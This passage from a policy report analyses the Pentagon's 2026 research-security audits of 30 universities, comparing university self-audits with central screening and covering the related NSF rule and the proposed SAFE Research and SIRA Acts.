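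Her other worry is only partly justified. The order covered active ties, so it did not apply to a partnership that ended in 2019. But a university could have signed an agreement with Fudan in June, when Fudan was not on the list, and then had to audit it in August. Co-authored papers are a harder case, because the decision matrix applies the current list to older papers too.

The Pentagon said the audits were meant to protect taxpayer-funded research from unauthorized technology transfer, intellectual property theft and exploitation by adversaries. Joseph Jewell, the assistant secretary for science and technology, said that universities were critical partners in the Pentagon's research and that it therefore had to protect its investment in them. These are reasonable grounds for audits, but they apply equally to every university with a Pentagon grant.

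### The results of 19 October

Seven weeks after the deadline, the Pentagon announced that all 30 universities had "fully mitigated identified relationships" with institutions on the list. According to *Pentagon threatens universities that have ties to 'foreign entities of concern'* (Harper, 2026), the audits had led to more than 80 "termination-related actions", or about three per university.

The figure is hard to interpret because the Pentagon did not define a termination-related action, which might mean closing a joint laboratory or letting an unused exchange agreement lapse. The total also includes "precautionary" terminations of ties to organizations that are not on the list, and the Pentagon did not say how many. The universities could therefore have ended close to 80 ties to listed institutions, or far fewer.

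It is also unclear whether all 30 universities had such a tie. A university that found none could truthfully say that it had dealt with every relationship it identified. However, Michael's comment suggests that all 30 did have one. *Pentagon Says All 30 Audited Universities Cut Ties With Foreign Entities* (2026) quotes him as saying that the Pentagon "went 30-for-30" in working with the universities to end relationships with malign foreign entities.

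The order had also called for an assessment of exposed research, but the announced results cover only relationships. The Pentagon reported no stolen data or export violations, gave no estimate of harm, and did not explain how it had checked the universities' reports. The audits are decent evidence that major universities still had some ties in the summer of 2026 that the Pentagon disliked, but they provide little evidence about whether those ties had done any damage.

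The Pentagon did not single out any university for criticism, and Harper found no sign in the announcement that any of the 30 would lose money. The Pentagon said the seven it praised had gone "above and beyond". Michael warned universities in general that those that fail to meet research security standards are "on notice". The Pentagon added that it would keep assessing universities that retain problematic relationships with listed institutions, which Harper took as a hint of further audits.

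### Searching from the inside and from the outside

Such an audit and the automated vetting ordered in January look for some of the same ties, but in different records. Braverman and colleagues suggested that universities search their foreign gifts and contracts, faculty affiliations, technology licenses, visiting researchers, and foreign access to laboratories, samples and computers. Few of these records are public. A central screening tool would work mainly from disclosure forms, publications and web pages, so each approach would miss things the other could find.

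| Tie | University searching its own records | Pentagon screening researchers centrally |
|---|---|---|
| Joint laboratory under a contract the university signed | Should find it | Finds it if a paper or web page mentions it |
| Visiting scholar from a listed university | Should find it | Often misses it |
| Paper with a co-author at a listed university | Finds it only by searching publications | Finds it easily, with some wrong matches |
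| Paid post abroad that a professor has concealed | Usually misses it | Finds it if a paper or foreign web page reveals it |

The biggest weakness of the university's search is that it can miss jobs that professors conceal. Charles Lieber and Feng Tao both deceived their universities about their work in China. Asking them to fill in another form would have achieved little, but searching Chinese web pages might have revealed some of that work.

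However, universities have a large advantage in telling apart people with the same name, because a chemist's department knows where he was last year. It can also find out whether a joint paper came from two years of shared laboratory work or from a single email.

The two approaches also create different incentives. If a screening tool flags a harmless tie, an analyst can dismiss the flag. A university that could lose its federal research money over one relationship has good reason to end harmless ones too, particularly with two weeks to decide. The precautionary terminations may be an example, although some may have been wise, since an unlisted company can belong to a listed institution. Braverman and colleagues told universities that the goal "should not be automatic termination" and that they should record why they were keeping lower-risk relationships. But the Pentagon praised universities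 that did more than the minimum, which encourages them to end those relationships.

A scientist who loses a collaboration in this way may also have less protection than one whose proposal the Pentagon rejects. The right to appeal under the fiscal 2024 defense act applies when the Pentagon rejects a proposal, but a professor whose university cancels a project with Shanghai on its own initiative would have to rely on whatever procedure the university offers.

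It would probably be best for the Pentagon to search public records for possible ties, and for the university to then check the professor's identity, the dates and what the collaboration involved before anyone ended it. If the Pentagon did send the 30 universities specific risks in August, it was already doing something like this, but its deadline left little time for the checks.

Other agencies are putting the burden on universities. In July the National Science Foundation proposed to bar the use of its money for collaborations with Chinese organizations on US restricted lists, according to George Washington University's August federal update. Universities would have to certify that they weren't collaborating with those organizations or their staff. The foundation planned for the rule to take effect on 1 October. The government wouldn't need screening software for this, but universities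 would need some way of knowing who their professors were working with.

### From the SAFE Research Act to the SIRA Act

The House committee had wanted Congress to write stricter rules into law. AIP reported that lawmakers left the resulting bill, the SAFE Research Act, out of the fiscal 2026 defense act. But Congress passes a new defense act each year, so supporters can offer the bill again for fiscal 2027.

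When Moolenaar welcomed the university audits in August, he urged Congress to pass a different bill, the Securing Innovation and Research from Adversaries Act, or SIRA Act. It would prohibit all federal research funding for collaborations with organizations that the government has determined to be a security or other risk. The Pentagon's matrix already does much of this for Pentagon grants, and the National Science Foundation's proposal would do some of it for the foundation's grants. The SIRA Act would set one standard across the government, and a later administration could not withdraw it on its own, as it could an agency's policy.

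### The tool, the repository and the damage assessment

The Pentagon disclosed almost nothing new about the automated vetting in its summer announcements. In July it referred to Michael's "recent directives" on protecting fundamental research but didn't say how far they had been carried out. Neither the August order nor the results published in October mention the vetting tool, the shared repository of risk reviews or the damage assessment.

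The Pentagon's silence about the tool is weak evidence that it did not exist, because the announcements were about universities and the Pentagon keeps the details of its threat assessments secret. It could have been using a tool by then, perhaps even to draw up the notices. But nothing it said about the audits implied that they needed one. The Transportation Department, by contrast, has been open about its AI screening.

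The repository would be a natural place to store what the 30 universities reported, so that a reviewer in 2027 could see that a tie had ended and wouldn't ask for mitigation again.

The October announcement included no findings from the damage assessment, which was not due to end until early 2027.
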